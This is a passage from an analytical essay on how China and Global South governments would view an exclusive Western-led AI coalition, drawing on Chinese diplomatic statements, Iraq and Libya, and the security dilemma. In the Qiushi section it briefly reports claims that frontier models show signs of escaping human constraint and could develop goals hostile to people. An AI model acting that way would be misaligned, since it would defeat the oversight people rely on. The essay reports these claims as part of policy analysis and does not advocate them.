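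China's tone softened in July 2025. The thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and calls the United Nations the "main channel" for governance. It does not criticize exclusive groups or coercion. The plan aims to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. It does not define "non-sensitive", so any government, including China's, could decide that its best technology is sensitive.

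A year later, Chinese diplomats took a broader claim to a new UN forum on cyberspace security. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) that, after cyber sovereignty, China was putting forward "the important principle of respecting digital sovereignty". The older principle mainly defended a government's control over networks and content inside its borders, while the new one also concerns what comes in from outside. The ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) says that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and that "No country should be forced to take sides."

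Two other passages in the position paper apply directly to a coalition. The first says that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance, and that private-sector governance should not replace governance by states. Anthropic, an American company, decides which foreign banks may use its best model for finding software flaws, which would violate the principle on private-sector governance even if the company chose well. The second passage says that no country may sabotage another's critical infrastructure through cyber means, which would prohibit several ways of disabling a rogue AI abroad.

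The foreign ministry applied the doctrine on 19 August 2026, when journalists asked about the American plan to tell partner countries that they could not belong to competing AI initiatives. A spokesperson answered that all countries have the right to choose their partners "in light of their national conditions and development needs", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

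On 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains, the spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity. Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive "small circles" (小圈子), according to 京报网's *外交部：人工智能是全人类的共同财富，不应当搞封闭排他的“小圈子”* (2026), on the Beijing Daily website. In 2023 China had opposed groups formed *to obstruct* others. Mao's short answer dropped that qualification and objected to exclusive groups as such. Mao may have only been brief, but the broader objection would rule out most alliances.

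### Three claims that need separate answers

Chinese statements usually don't distinguish between an equal right to develop AI, freedom to choose partners, and a ban on using AI to intervene in politics. A coalition could satisfy any one of these principles while violating the other two.

**An equal right to develop AI.** In its 2023 initiative, Beijing says all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. International law mostly supports this if it means only that nobody may sabotage a lawful foreign project. But Beijing also counts the refusal to sell chips as an obstruction. A right to develop something does not normally oblige others to supply the parts, and the International Court of Justice found no such general duty in the Nicaragua case.

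The claim is stronger as an argument about fairness. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, cited World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. For countries so far behind, a right that never includes access to chips is worth little. But China may still not be the right country to make this argument. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says China calls for openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and models "at this stage", according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*.

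Some Chinese scholars take a milder position. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), written at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns and objects only to excessive fragmentation. A coalition could bargain with someone who holds that view, since they would be arguing over which chips to restrict and how many.

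The claim that states should be **free to choose their partners** matters most to countries caught between Washington and Beijing. The China Daily editorial *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026) argued that the United States was forcing an "either-or choice" on countries that wanted to deal with both. Any government that hedges between the two can agree without admiring China. The doctrine also now has an organization behind it, WAICO, which had grown to 38 signatories by August, according to Stanciuc's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

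But if states may pick their partners, they may also form a coalition that excludes others, and Mao's complaint of 16 November was about a choice that ten governments had freely made. China cannot easily say that the members had no right to join, though it can object that the coalition harms outsiders.

The doctrine holds that AI suppliers from any country should not use AI to intervene in politics. Its obvious target is an uncensorable American service for Chinese dissidents. It might also cover value alignment, the process by which companies train values into their models. One Chinese scholar, quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), accepted that value alignment must address universal technical risks but said it should not enforce "a singular ideological template".

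The distinction is useful because a model does not impose an ideology by refusing to help make a nerve agent, but it arguably does by offering unprompted opinions on multiparty elections. The same test applies to Chinese products. Basu warns that a Chinese-made language model might automatically censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs. If a Kenyan user could not get an answer about a protest that Kenyan law allows, a Chinese company would be shaping Kenyan politics, contrary to the 2023 initiative.

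### When may China get involved abroad?

Chinese scholars have argued for years over how strictly their government should keep to non-interference. As Chinese companies and workers spread across Africa and the Middle East, staying out of other countries' crises became harder. In 2011, the year China evacuated more than 35,000 of its citizens from Libya, Wang Yizhou of Peking University published a book proposing "creative involvement" (创造性介入).

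Wang wanted China to mediate, provide public goods and protect its people abroad instead of standing by. He presented this as a development of non-interference, distinct from Western intervention, which he thought imposed solutions by force. China had already taken some steps of this kind. In 2007 its envoys helped persuade Sudan to accept peacekeepers in Darfur, and from late 2008 its navy escorted merchant ships off Somalia, with Security Council authorization and the consent of Somalia's transitional government.

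In March 2011 China abstained on the Security Council resolution that authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, which allowed it to pass. NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Chinese diplomats concluded that the West had used a mandate to protect civilians to change a government. That October, China joined Russia in vetoing a resolution on Syria.

"Creative involvement" allows a good deal of work on AI safety. Chinese experts could test another country's models at its request, or help trace a rogue system with the approval of the states whose networks it had entered. The concept would not allow a coalition to disable a data centre over the host government's objections. After Libya, Beijing would be suspicious of even a narrow UN mandate to stop a dangerous AI project, especially if the coalition carrying it out had also written about promoting democracy.

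### The *Qiushi* essay on dangerous AI

Beijing rejects the coalition, and in September 2026 it came close to rejecting the danger from AI as well. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". The column suggests that Chinese leaders were more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

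Two months later, on the day of Mao's statement about small circles, *Qiushi* published a much darker assessment, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The writer warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The writer added that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

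Anthropic could have published most of that passage. Yet in the same essay Qing Yuan accused "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of treating all of AI as a security matter, imposing repeated export controls, and bypassing the United Nations to form clubs that ignore what the Global South wants. Qing Yuan objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that these steps destroy trust between the major powers and so delay the joint work on risk assessment and military AI that the danger requires.

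A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still deny that a group of other states has the right to decide who gets access to it. The essay therefore weakens a common assumption among supporters of an entente, that outsiders will accept its leadership once they understand the risk. Someone at the centre of the Chinese system understands the risk well enough to write about it in the Party's main journal, and still rejects the entente's leadership.

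The essay is weaker on what should happen instead. Qing Yuan admitted that negotiations on a single technical standard can take years and that the United Nations struggles to coordinate the field. The essay still recommends starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. If AI could soon escape human control, this order leaves the most urgent problem until near the end. Coalition supporters would have a good answer if they could show that their own approach was faster and did not destroy the trust it would later need.

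It is also unclear how far the essay speaks for the government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

Donald Trump said that he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. If the two presidents do agree on rules, their group will be smaller than Pax Silica. Beijing could correctly say that two states may bind themselves without binding anyone else, but an entente's founders would defend their own agreement in the same way.

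### Does China follow its own rule?

The record of the past decade offers plenty of material to anyone who wants to charge Beijing with hypocrisy. The clearest cases involve trade.

In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defense system, to protect itself from North Korea. Chinese authorities then closed dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, which had supplied the land, citing fire-safety faults. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017.

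In 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China then put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley and up to 218 per cent on Australian wine. In November 2020, the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of fourteen grievances, including Australia's law against foreign interference and public funding for research critical of China at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publishes The Strategist.

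In late 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and Lithuanian exporters could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs. Multinational companies reported pressure to drop Lithuanian parts. The European Union brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization and later suspended it.

Chinese officials seldom admit that they are imposing a penalty. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, had suggested that an attack on Taiwan might bring in Japanese forces, and in November 2025 reporters asked whether China had halted seafood imports from Japan. China's commerce ministry said it had "no information to share", but added that Japan could not expect to benefit from the relationship while hurting Chinese people's feelings (MOFCOM, 2025).

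Beijing's main defence is that the other side interfered first. It regards Taiwan as part of China, so in its view Lithuania and Japan had meddled in Chinese affairs and China was entitled to respond. This is consistent if one accepts the premise about Taiwan. The defence is much less convincing for South Korea, which was deciding how to defend its own territory. Beijing said the system's radar could see deep into China and so damaged Chinese security. But if that justifies economic pressure, a coalition could use the same argument to put economic pressure on China over an AI project that frightened the coalition's members.

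Beijing could describe Australia's demand for an inquiry in Wuhan as interference, but in its list of grievances it also demanded changes to Australia's laws and research funding, which are clearly internal affairs.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, much of this pressure, like an American refusal to sell chips, was probably not unlawful intervention, although some of it may have violated trade agreements. Either economic pressure on a smaller state's policy is interference, and Beijing has interfered repeatedly, or it is ordinary statecraft, and the complaint against an American chip embargo is much weaker.

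Russia's invasion of Ukraine tests the doctrine's central promise. China abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion in March 2022 and has avoided calling it one. In its twelve-point peace paper of 2023, China called first for respecting the sovereignty of all countries, then for taking seriously the "legitimate security interests and concerns" of all countries, Russia included. Three weeks before the invasion, Xi and Vladimir Putin had jointly opposed further enlargement of NATO.

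That last position is hard to reconcile with the statement of 19 August 2026. If every country may choose its AI partners, it is unclear why Ukraine may not choose its military allies. Beijing answers that no state should strengthen its security at the expense of another's, and that expanding military blocs does this. The same objection would apply to an AI coalition with drones and cyberweapons. But the argument lets a powerful state's fears limit a weaker neighbour's choices, and Washington could also use it against a country that wanted to join WAICO.

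### China's own technology controls

China also restricts exports. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell certain products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Officials would decide case by case on supplies for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. The rule closely resembled American controls on foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing suspended it for a year that November, after a truce with Washington.

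Beijing has kept using narrower export controls. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. MOFCOM (2026) cited national security, China's non-proliferation duties, and the American list of "Chinese military companies", which it called "egregious". Washington also cites the first two reasons for its chip controls. The Strategist calls Xi's complaint that others overstretch national security "particularly rich", because Beijing has itself treated trade, data and rare earths as security matters.

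The third reason is Beijing's main answer. Officials say that China did not start this contest and restricts exports only to defend itself. The timing partly supports them, since the main American chip controls date from October 2022 and China's curbs on the chipmaking metals gallium and germanium followed in 2023. But in 2010, Japanese importers reported a halt in rare-earth shipments from China during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Beijing denied that there was an embargo.

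Concerns about spying and sabotage depend less on who acted first. Basu mentions allegations that equipment from Chinese companies contains backdoors, hidden access points that would let China spy on the countries that bought it. In 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. If the accusation is right, the hackers were preparing to do what the July 2026 position paper forbids.

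### What inconsistency proves

China's breaches of the non-interference principle don't refute it, because a rule can be sound even if its loudest advocate breaks it. They are even less of a reason to dismiss objections from other countries that rely on the principle. Kenya had no part in China's duties on Australian barley, so those duties don't affect the merits of Kenya's objection to a coalition it never joined.

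China's conduct is better evidence of what it would do with power of its own. A government that depends on Chinese models and data centres should not count on China's promise to attach no political conditions, especially if that government has dealings with Taiwan. This risk gives outside states a reason to hedge, and a coalition competing with China for customers could fairly point it out, but it does not show that the coalition would treat those states better.

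The record also suggests that Beijing is more flexible than its statements imply. It has accepted peacekeepers, sanctions on North Korea and limits on its own nuclear testing when it judged that they served its interests. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, insisted that a part in AI governance must not become "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". The article objects to a few countries deciding who takes part, so Beijing might accept rules it helped write that it would call interference if they were written in San Francisco.

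## Why do many Global South governments distrust Western-led security arrangements?

Many governments in the Global South would object to an exclusive AI coalition without any prompting from Beijing. European empires ruled many of their countries within living memory, and Western governments have since used force for purposes well beyond those they announced. Officials who expect an AI coalition to exceed its stated purposes too are predicting from past cases. They may be wrong this time, but the coalition cannot reassure them by pointing to its good intentions, because earlier coalitions also claimed to mean well and often did.

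### A law that left most of the world out

In the usual account of international law, Europeans worked out the equality of sovereign states after 1648 and gradually extended it to everyone else. In *The Evolution of International Law*, Antony Anghie asks how anyone decided that the others were not sovereign in the first place. Anghie is a leading figure in Third World Approaches to International Law, a school that studies how empire shaped the law states still use.

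Anghie begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured in the 1530s on Spain's claims in the Americas. Vitoria held that the Indians were rational and that one natural law bound them and the Spanish alike. But that law gave the Spanish a right to travel and trade in Indian lands, and Vitoria counted keeping them out as an act of war, so Spain could fight in self-defence. The rule formally applied to both sides, but only the Spanish were in a position to use it.

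By the nineteenth century, European lawyers taught that a state was bound only by rules it had accepted, but they reserved full statehood for peoples they considered civilized. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, proposed in 1894 that the test of civilization was whether a people could provide a government under which Europeans could live securely. Siam avoided colonization but still had to sign treaties that exempted foreigners from its laws. In Africa, colonial powers recognized the legal standing of local rulers only when those rulers signed away their land.

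After independence, the new states held a majority in the UN General Assembly. They used it to pass resolutions for a New International Economic Order, which would have given them more control over foreign companies and their own natural resources. Western governments answered that they were not bound by rules they had not accepted. They also insisted that the new states, as a condition of independence, were bound by older economic rules that the West had written. Countries that joined Amodei's coalition late would similarly have to accept rules written by others.

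Anghie's history explains why many diplomats ask who wrote a rule before they discuss whether it is a good one. It does not prove that every rule written by Westerners is a disguised attempt to dominate other countries. A ban on AI systems that help people make nerve agents, for example, would protect Kenyans as well as Americans. Anghie also does not want poorer countries to abandon international law, because that would leave it to the powerful.

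### Non-alignment as a demand for a seat

In September 1961, the leaders of 25 countries met in Belgrade and founded the Non-Aligned Movement, which now has about 120 members. They agreed to stay out of Cold War military alliances, but in their declaration they demanded a part in settling questions of peace and security, arguing that a war between the blocs would not spare the countries that had joined neither. They also wanted non-aligned states at every future world conference on disarmament.

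Countries outside the two Cold War blocs got some of what they asked for in 1962, when eight of them, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Nigeria, took part in a new disarmament committee in Geneva. But the United States and the Soviet Union still settled the most important matters between themselves.

The same argument applies to AI. If a runaway system could harm people in Ethiopia, Ethiopia has reason to want a say in how others manage the risk, even if it never builds a large model.

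### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002, the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, and weapons inspectors returned that month. In December, President George W. Bush decided that inspections would not work and that the United States would take military action early in 2003. To help British Prime Minister Tony Blair, Bush agreed to seek a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its chance.

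In early 2003, the United States and Britain sought support for a second Security Council resolution on Iraq. Several of the votes they needed belonged to countries such as Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea and Pakistan. American and British officials asked these delegations to believe intelligence they could not check. In early March, a British newspaper published a leaked memo in which an American intelligence official sought British help in eavesdropping on the same delegations. Most of the Council wanted weapons inspections to continue. The resolution never came to a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March.

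After Britain's seven-year official inquiry into the Iraq War, Chilcot (2016) said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that there had been no imminent threat and that the policy of containing Iraq could have continued for some time. The team that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. By July 2009, the war and the disorder that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and driven more than a million people from their homes.

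Blair's government claimed to be acting for the international community to uphold the Security Council's authority. Chilcot concluded that Britain was undermining that authority. An AI coalition that offered to protect the whole world would be making a claim much like the Blair government's.

The Chilcot report found that British officials had an "ingrained belief" that Iraq was hiding weapons, that nobody challenged it properly, and that ministers presented it with more certainty than the evidence justified. It did not accuse Blair of inventing the threat, and suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. For an outside state, this is less comforting than a lie would have been, because an honest coalition can make the same mistake. Inspectors were still checking the claim when the invasion began, but other governments had no way to make the United States and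 Britain wait for the answer.

Outsiders had little remedy after the Iraq War either. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair accepted responsibility "in full", but he had left office nine years earlier.

Some of the evidence about AI is easier to check, because outside researchers can test a released model themselves. But a claim that a foreign laboratory was months away from losing control of its system would probably rest on secret intelligence. Like the Angolan delegate in 2003, an Indonesian official would have little way to check it.

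In 2006, Anghie saw the Iraq war as part of an older pattern. The Bush administration wanted to turn Middle Eastern countries into peaceful democracies because it believed the United States could be safe no other way. Amodei's 2024 strategy also tied security to the spread of democracy, which may remind Iraqis of the Bush administration's reasoning.

### Libya, 2011

In Libya, the intervening states had legal authority, which they had lacked in Iraq. They could also invoke the "responsibility to protect", which all UN member states had endorsed in 2005. Under this doctrine, each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government manifestly fails to do so, other states may act together through the Security Council, by force if necessary.

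In 2000, African governments gave the African Union a right to intervene in its member states in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. So the anger over NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya did not come only from governments that regard sovereignty as absolute.

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. The Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa voted in favour (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 1973 (2011)*, 2011).

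Supporters of the Libya resolution stressed that its sole objective was to protect civilians, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). The American ambassador, Susan Rice, added that Libyans should decide Libya's future. Five states abstained. India's delegate objected that nobody knew for certain who would enforce the measures, and Russia's delegate asked what the limits would be. Brazil's delegate feared that force would cause "more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to help.

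NATO kept bombing Libya long after Benghazi was out of immediate danger, and France gave weapons to the rebels despite a UN arms embargo. CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona, reported during the campaign that many early supporters of the mission felt deceived. By June 2011, South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, was accusing NATO of abusing the resolution his government had voted for. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

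South Africa could not take back its vote because the resolution had no end date, and stopping the operation early would have required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

The NATO governments had a serious defence of their intervention in Libya, because it was hard to protect civilians while the man ordering the attacks stayed in power. The British government said its actions "undoubtedly" saved lives, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*. The government was responding to a parliamentary committee that had found the policy rested on "erroneous assumptions". Even the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that Britain had at first wanted to protect civilians, according to Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016).

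The first assurances about Libya may well have been sincere. The intervening states expanded their aim because they came to believe that they could not remove the danger without removing the government. An AI coalition could reason the same way. It might start by disabling one dangerous system, find that the host government was rebuilding it, and decide that the government was the problem. A government outside the coalition that remembers Libya would want to know in advance when the operation would end and who could stop it.

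Brazil tried to turn this experience into a rule. In September 2011 its president, Dilma Rousseff, told the General Assembly that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect but very little about responsibility *while* protecting. According to *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013), a group of young diplomats quickly drafted a concept paper. Brazil presented it to the Security Council that November.

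The Government of Brazil wanted to place conditions on military intervention rather than ban it. States would have to exhaust peaceful means first. The Council would then have to authorize any military action, limit its scope and duration, and monitor how the intervening states used that authority.

Western diplomats worried that the requirement to try everything else first would delay action until it was too late. Brazil did not relax the requirement until UN debates in 2012, after its term had ended and it had lost its platform on the Council. *Brazil's Responsibility while Protecting* asks in its subtitle whether this was a failed attempt by the Global South to create a norm. If success means a binding procedure, the attempt failed, because the Council never adopted one. The Government of Brazil (2014) later said that the first consideration in such crises should be "not making matters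 worse".

The distrust also harmed Syrian civilians, who had done nothing to cause the quarrel over Libya. When China and Russia vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, Brazil, India and South Africa abstained.

Precedents can also help governments the West opposes. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 over Kosovo without UN Security Council authorization, and some lawyers defended the campaign as "illegal but legitimate". *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that Russia later cited such arguments to justify annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine.

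### Attitudes since 2021

The war in Ukraine is a good test of how far other governments will now follow Western ones. On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion, but only about 45 governments imposed sanctions. Most of those were in Europe or allied to the United States, and none were in Africa or South America.

About a hundred governments voted at the UN to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine but declined to join the coalition punishing it. Kenya was one of them. Its ambassador had compared Ukraine's position to that of African states, which inherited borders drawn by empires and chose to live with them, yet Kenya imposed no sanctions. Distrust of the West only partly explains why countries stayed out of the sanctions. Many poorer countries also needed Russian grain and fertilizer, and India depended on Russian weapons.

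Surveys show mixed public attitudes toward Western powers. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A median of 37 per cent across these countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 27 per cent for China. Pew also found that year that most Kenyans and most Nigerians viewed both the United States and China favourably.

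Southeast Asian elites are divided over whether to side with the United States or China. In early 2025, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked 2,023 officials, academics, businesspeople and others which of the two their region should side with if it had to choose. About 52 per cent picked the United States and 48 per cent China. A year earlier, China had been slightly ahead.

People in poorer countries may also distrust the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. But that poll predates ChatGPT, and people who distrust AI don't necessarily distrust the governments that want to control it. They might even welcome a coalition that promised to restrain AI.

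*Pragmatic Pluralism* (Turobov, 2026) analysed 327 policy documents from four international groupings between 2015 and 2024 and concluded that the global majority is rejecting a choice between Washington and Beijing. Two of the groupings, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, include both the United States and China, so their documents are imperfect evidence of what poorer countries want. Documents from the other two, the African Union and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, are better evidence.

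### AI rules written by a few

So far, these governments have little reason to expect better treatment on AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Some African and Asian governments were also outside earlier arrangements that restricted nuclear technology.

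*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, had 16 signatories by July 2025. None came from the Global Majority, the paper's term for roughly the same countries as the Global South. But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate the treaty, and countries outside Europe may sign it. So part of what looks like exclusion is a choice not to sign, or a lack of officials and money to implement the treaty.

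Many more countries took part in the AI ethics recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. UNESCO has 194 member states, but the recommendation binds none of them. Okolo and Raji argue that countries need to help create agreements from the start, and that inviting them to the margins of a meeting or asking them to sign a finished text is not enough.

The states that draft a security arrangement influence which dangers it addresses. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy groups the main risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. These include water use by data centres, biased systems, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A coalition formed to address rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction would have a very different list. African officials could consider both lists reasonable and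 still object if only one received funding and enforcement.

*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026), a commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes what governments without large AI companies faced in July 2026. Within two weeks, the United Nations opened its first global dialogue on AI governance, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded American standards body, and China presented its new organization. The United States was already running Pax Silica, which Schoemaker describes as conditional on geopolitical alignment. In Schoemaker's account, governments were choosing among patrons when the more important question was whether they had to choose one.

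Schoemaker especially objects that advocates of radical action treat a contestable forecast about AI as settled, then present hard bargains as the only responsible course. Chilcot made a similar criticism of the case for war in Iraq. But an uncertain forecast can still justify preparing for the worst, because governments that wait for certainty will act too late if Amodei is right that extremely powerful AI is a year or two away.

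Schoemaker instead favours countries pooling their money, computing power and purchasing so that they can bargain as a group. African states set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 to start this, after announcing a $60 billion AI fund earlier that year. Schoemaker concedes that little of the money has been paid out. The plan also depends on cheaper, openly available models remaining good enough to build on, so a coalition that restricted those models for safety reasons would weaken the plan.

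### Fear of China, and rulers who fear their own citizens

China is an uncomfortable alternative. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that countries outside the three main regulatory blocs (the American, the Chinese and the European) will face real disadvantages whatever they choose, and that China's model lacks a commitment to rights. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after Chinese troops killed 20 of its soldiers on their disputed border. The Chinese coastguard regularly rams Philippine ships or sprays them with water cannon, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases.

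Governments wary of Western security arrangements have still asked for Western help when they were losing a war. In November 1962, as Chinese troops advanced across the Himalayas, Nehru, a founder of non-alignment, wrote to President Kennedy asking for squadrons of American fighter aircraft. Iraq's government asked for American air strikes in 2014, when Islamic State was approaching Baghdad. Iraqi leaders had strong reasons to distrust Washington eleven years after the US-led invasion, but they needed help and could set some of the terms.

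A ruler who speaks of sovereignty may also be protecting his own hold on power. Shortly before Uganda's election in January 2021, Facebook removed accounts that it linked to a government campaign to manipulate public debate. President Yoweri Museveni blocked the platform and complained that outsiders had no right to decide who was good and who was bad in Uganda. His government then cut off the internet during the vote.

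Anghie acknowledges that post-colonial states also brutalized minorities, peasants, women and indigenous peoples. Human rights law appealed to many Third World scholars for that reason, although they knew Western governments could use it as a pretext to intervene. A Ugandan journalist might share Museveni's suspicion of an American-led AI coalition and still want the uncensorable AI service that Amodei proposed.

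## How do outside states read AI measures that a coalition calls defensive?

An outside government cannot see a coalition's intentions, so it has to judge a measure largely by what the measure would let the coalition do. Restricting chips, giving friends early use of a hacking model and watching foreign networks could all protect the world from dangerous AI, but they would also be useful to a coalition that wanted to dominate it. Memories of Iraq and Libya make some governments quicker to assume the worst, but the same fear can arise even between states that have no old quarrel and only want to be safe.

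### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but states have few precautions that harmless. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but a fleet that could protect British trade could also cut off another country's trade.

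A state that wants only to keep what it has buys arms because it cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions. The neighbour cannot be sure either, and knows that even honest leaders cannot bind their successors, so it arms too. The first state knows that its own aims are peaceful and assumes that the neighbour knows this as well. It therefore takes the neighbour's arms as a sign of aggression and buys more of its own, and both states end up less safe after spending a great deal of money.

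In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a country planning an attack need fear the new NATO treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate the mistake of treating any Soviet objection as proof that the Soviets planned to attack. Supporters of an AI entente would repeat the mistake if they took China's complaints about chip controls as proof that China meant to misuse the chips.

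How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell defence from offence | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | Some mutual fear, but peaceful states can usually be safe together |
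| States can tell defence from offence | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a build-up gives warning | Very little to fear |

Even a fort, which cannot move, does not always reassure other states. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany's western fortifications could keep the French army out. The fortifications would protect Germany in the west while it moved against its neighbours in the east.

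### Why AI makes the dilemma worse

AI comes uncomfortably close to the top left of that table. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finds the same software flaws whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that AI built to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities, and may shift the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that are hard to predict.

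Anthropic hopes that its programme will eventually give defenders of software a permanent advantage, which would give everyone a little less to fear. But finding a flaw is now much faster than fixing it, because engineers have to check each report, write a fix and get it to users. If a coalition repaired its own systems first, it would be well protected for a time while others were not.

Outsiders have reason to fear that period, because a state that risks little retaliation can attack more safely. Nuclear strategists reached the same conclusion about missile defence. When two countries can each destroy the other's cities, neither dares to strike. If one of them builds a missile defence that works, it can threaten the other without expecting to suffer for it, so the defence is more alarming than another hundred missiles would be. Jervis says more generally that a state made invulnerable by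 being stronger than most others can use its security as a base from which to exploit them. The members of Amodei's coalition would share AI-based cyberdefence and drones.

China and Russia also fear for their nuclear deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing limits through computer hardware, argues that fast progress in AI could undermine existing deterrents. An early lead might also help a country build the next generation of AI sooner, so a small gap could grow quickly. The paper concludes that states would want assurances about each other's AI projects. A rival might accept a guarantee that nobody would threaten its nuclear deterrent even if the overall balance of power shifted against it.

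Nobody knows whether AI can produce such a large advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the relevant capabilities speculative, but point out that an adversary could go to war over a threat that did not exist. Rapid AI progress makes this risk worse. A state that can survive a surprise can wait to see what its neighbour does, and many quarrels between peaceful states die down this way. But waiting is dangerous if Amodei is right that a country three years behind in AI would be like medieval swordsmen fighting Marines.

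Cyber operations are also hard to interpret. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a foreign agency that breaks into a network may be spying, preparing to destroy something, or trying to disable an attacker's tools, and it may want to be able to do more than one of these. A coalition that entered Indonesian networks to look for a rogue AI would leave much the same traces as one preparing to switch off the country's power grid.

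Friendly states read these measures differently. Once Hitler was in power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more arms, and Canada may feel the same about American AI. Jervis also observes that a single dominant nation has usually led the great campaigns of conquest, while coalitions of rough equals have mostly defended the existing order, because fear holds allies together better than the hope of gain. This argument favours an entente, but it is less convincing for one in which the United States supplies most of the best models and designs most of the best chips.

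### How much can a measure change an outsider's mind?

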